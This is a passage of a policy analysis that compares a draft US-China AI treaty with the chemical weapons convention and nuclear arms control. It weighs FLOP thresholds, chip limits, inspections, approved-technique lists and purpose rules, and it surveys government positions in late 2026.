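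The draft's challenge inspections are weaker than the CWC's. Three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council must vote to stop a requested inspection, but the draft requires every member of the governing council to agree to one, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the information the technical body collects and expecting them to use their own intelligence services.

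The host would also have 24 hours to let inspectors in, while a hidden site with 100,000 H100s might need only three hours to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run. Foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site during the wait, but the host could still send the model out over a network cable.

### Models and warheads

A trained model is small, secret and easy to hide, like a warhead. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. It gives off no radiation, so inspectors would have even less to detect than they do with a warhead.

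Some problems would be easier with AI models than with warheads. Inspectors could confirm that two copies of a model were identical by comparing their hashes, without the elaborate zero-knowledge methods physicists have designed for comparing warheads.

A country that wants a second warhead needs more plutonium, but a company can copy a model at almost no cost, so a limit of 1,550 copies would mean little. Inspectors who watched a crew dismantle a warhead would also know that the country had one fewer, but if they watched a company delete a model, they would not know whether another copy existed. Daley writes that a regime that detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

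Strategic arms negotiators controlled warheads by limiting the missiles and bombers that carried them. The equivalent for AI models would be to limit the chips they run on, since a model stored on a disk can do nothing by itself. A limit on chips would restrict how many copies could work at once, much as a limit on launchers restricted how many missiles could be ready to fire. This could help against dangers that depend on scale, such as a huge number of AI systems working together on AI research.

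The limit would be much less useful where one copy of a model is enough, for example if the model could teach someone to make a biological weapon. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The draft leaves a set of sixteen H100s undeclared, but their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory could hold a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. That copy would serve few users, but it might be enough for a criminal. The limit would also weaken as engineers found ways to run more copies on each chip, much as the launcher limits of 1972 became less useful when each missile could carry more warheads. Unlike launchers, chips also have civilian uses, and an inspector cannot tell from a chip which model it will run next.

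Scher and colleagues therefore concentrate on preventing dangerous models from being created. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, and the draft does not try to recall them, just as a fissile material cut-off treaty would leave existing stocks alone.

The 10²³ FLOP ceiling is meant to stop anyone from greatly improving these older models. But a small undeclared site with sixteen H100s could reach it in about 73 days, compared with two years for the main limit. The ceiling looks like the weakest of the three thresholds, and it protects against misuse of the models that are already hardest to control.

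### Approved techniques and scheduled chemicals

The draft also includes a list of approved AI techniques. Any run above 10²² FLOP could use only those techniques, and inspectors would check the code against the list. The CWC's schedules are also lists, but of suspicious chemicals, so a new nerve agent such as a Novichok could escape routine reporting until governments added it. Under the draft, a developer could not use a new technique in a large run until the technical body had approved it.

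A list of this kind should handle new techniques better, but it could also delay or block harmless ones. Every useful new technique would have to wait for approval, and either the United States or China could veto a change to the list. Developers and inspectors might also disagree about whether a small modification counts as a new technique. Chemists can settle such questions by looking at a molecule's structure, but AI techniques have no equally clear boundaries.

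The list does not apply to runs below 10²² FLOP, so a developer could try out a new method at that scale without approval. The draft's restrictions on research cover this gap. They apply to work on more efficient training, work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, training methods designed to avoid monitored sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would classify this work as either prohibited or controlled, and controlled work could continue under monitoring.

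How well interviews could enforce these rules depends on the number of researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. That is few enough to interview regularly. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a small group with ordinary computers would be hard to find.

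The CWC supplements its schedules with a purpose rule, and the draft has a limited version of one. The draft's first article forbids the development of superintelligence "by any means", and anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be attempting it. A fuller rule could extend that presumption to smaller runs. Work on general-purpose AI would then be unlawful unless its type and quantity fitted a permitted purpose.

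Such a rule would work for specialised systems. If a company said it was training a model to read X-rays, inspectors would expect mostly X-rays in the training data and a modest amount of computing. A large collection of general text would not fit that purpose, just as 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol would not fit a small ink business.

The test would work poorly for chatbots and other general-purpose models, because a lawful assistant and a step towards superintelligence might use the same data and code. They would differ mainly in the amount of computing, so inspectors would again have to rely on the FLOP limit. Superintelligence itself is also hard to test for. The draft defines it as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and nobody could safely confirm that a system met this definition.

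A purpose rule would still be worth including, because it would make it unlawful to use new techniques for a banned purpose even before anyone had classified them. It would not help inspectors find those techniques, just as the CWC's rule did not expose Novichoks.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

Some national and regional laws already define an object to regulate. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which the draft would ban a run. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. American export controls define restricted chips by their performance. According to Ansari, all the governments that used training thresholds relied on company figures and had no independent way to check them.

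The European limit also has a different purpose from the draft's. Ansari cites advice to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP, because more and more models exceed the current limit and the law is meant to identify the most advanced. Scher and colleagues expect to lower their limits, because they want to keep models' abilities below a fixed level. Two agreements that both count FLOP could therefore need to move their thresholds in opposite directions.

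The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed on anything to count. At their September summit, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

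Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans on 10 November, before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of the technology. He did not mention inspections or limits on training runs, chips or data centres. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

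The White House accord of 29 September is a voluntary agreement between Trump and six technology companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are ways for a company to supervise itself, and none of them gives a foreign government an object to check.

The incident channel resembles the message offices that Washington and Moscow used under New START, but lacks a shared database of declared objects. Scher and colleagues include such a channel in the second of six stages towards their full agreement. In that stage, the two governments would also begin to notify each other of training runs above an agreed size and share the locations and capacities of their data centres. Limits and inspections would come later.
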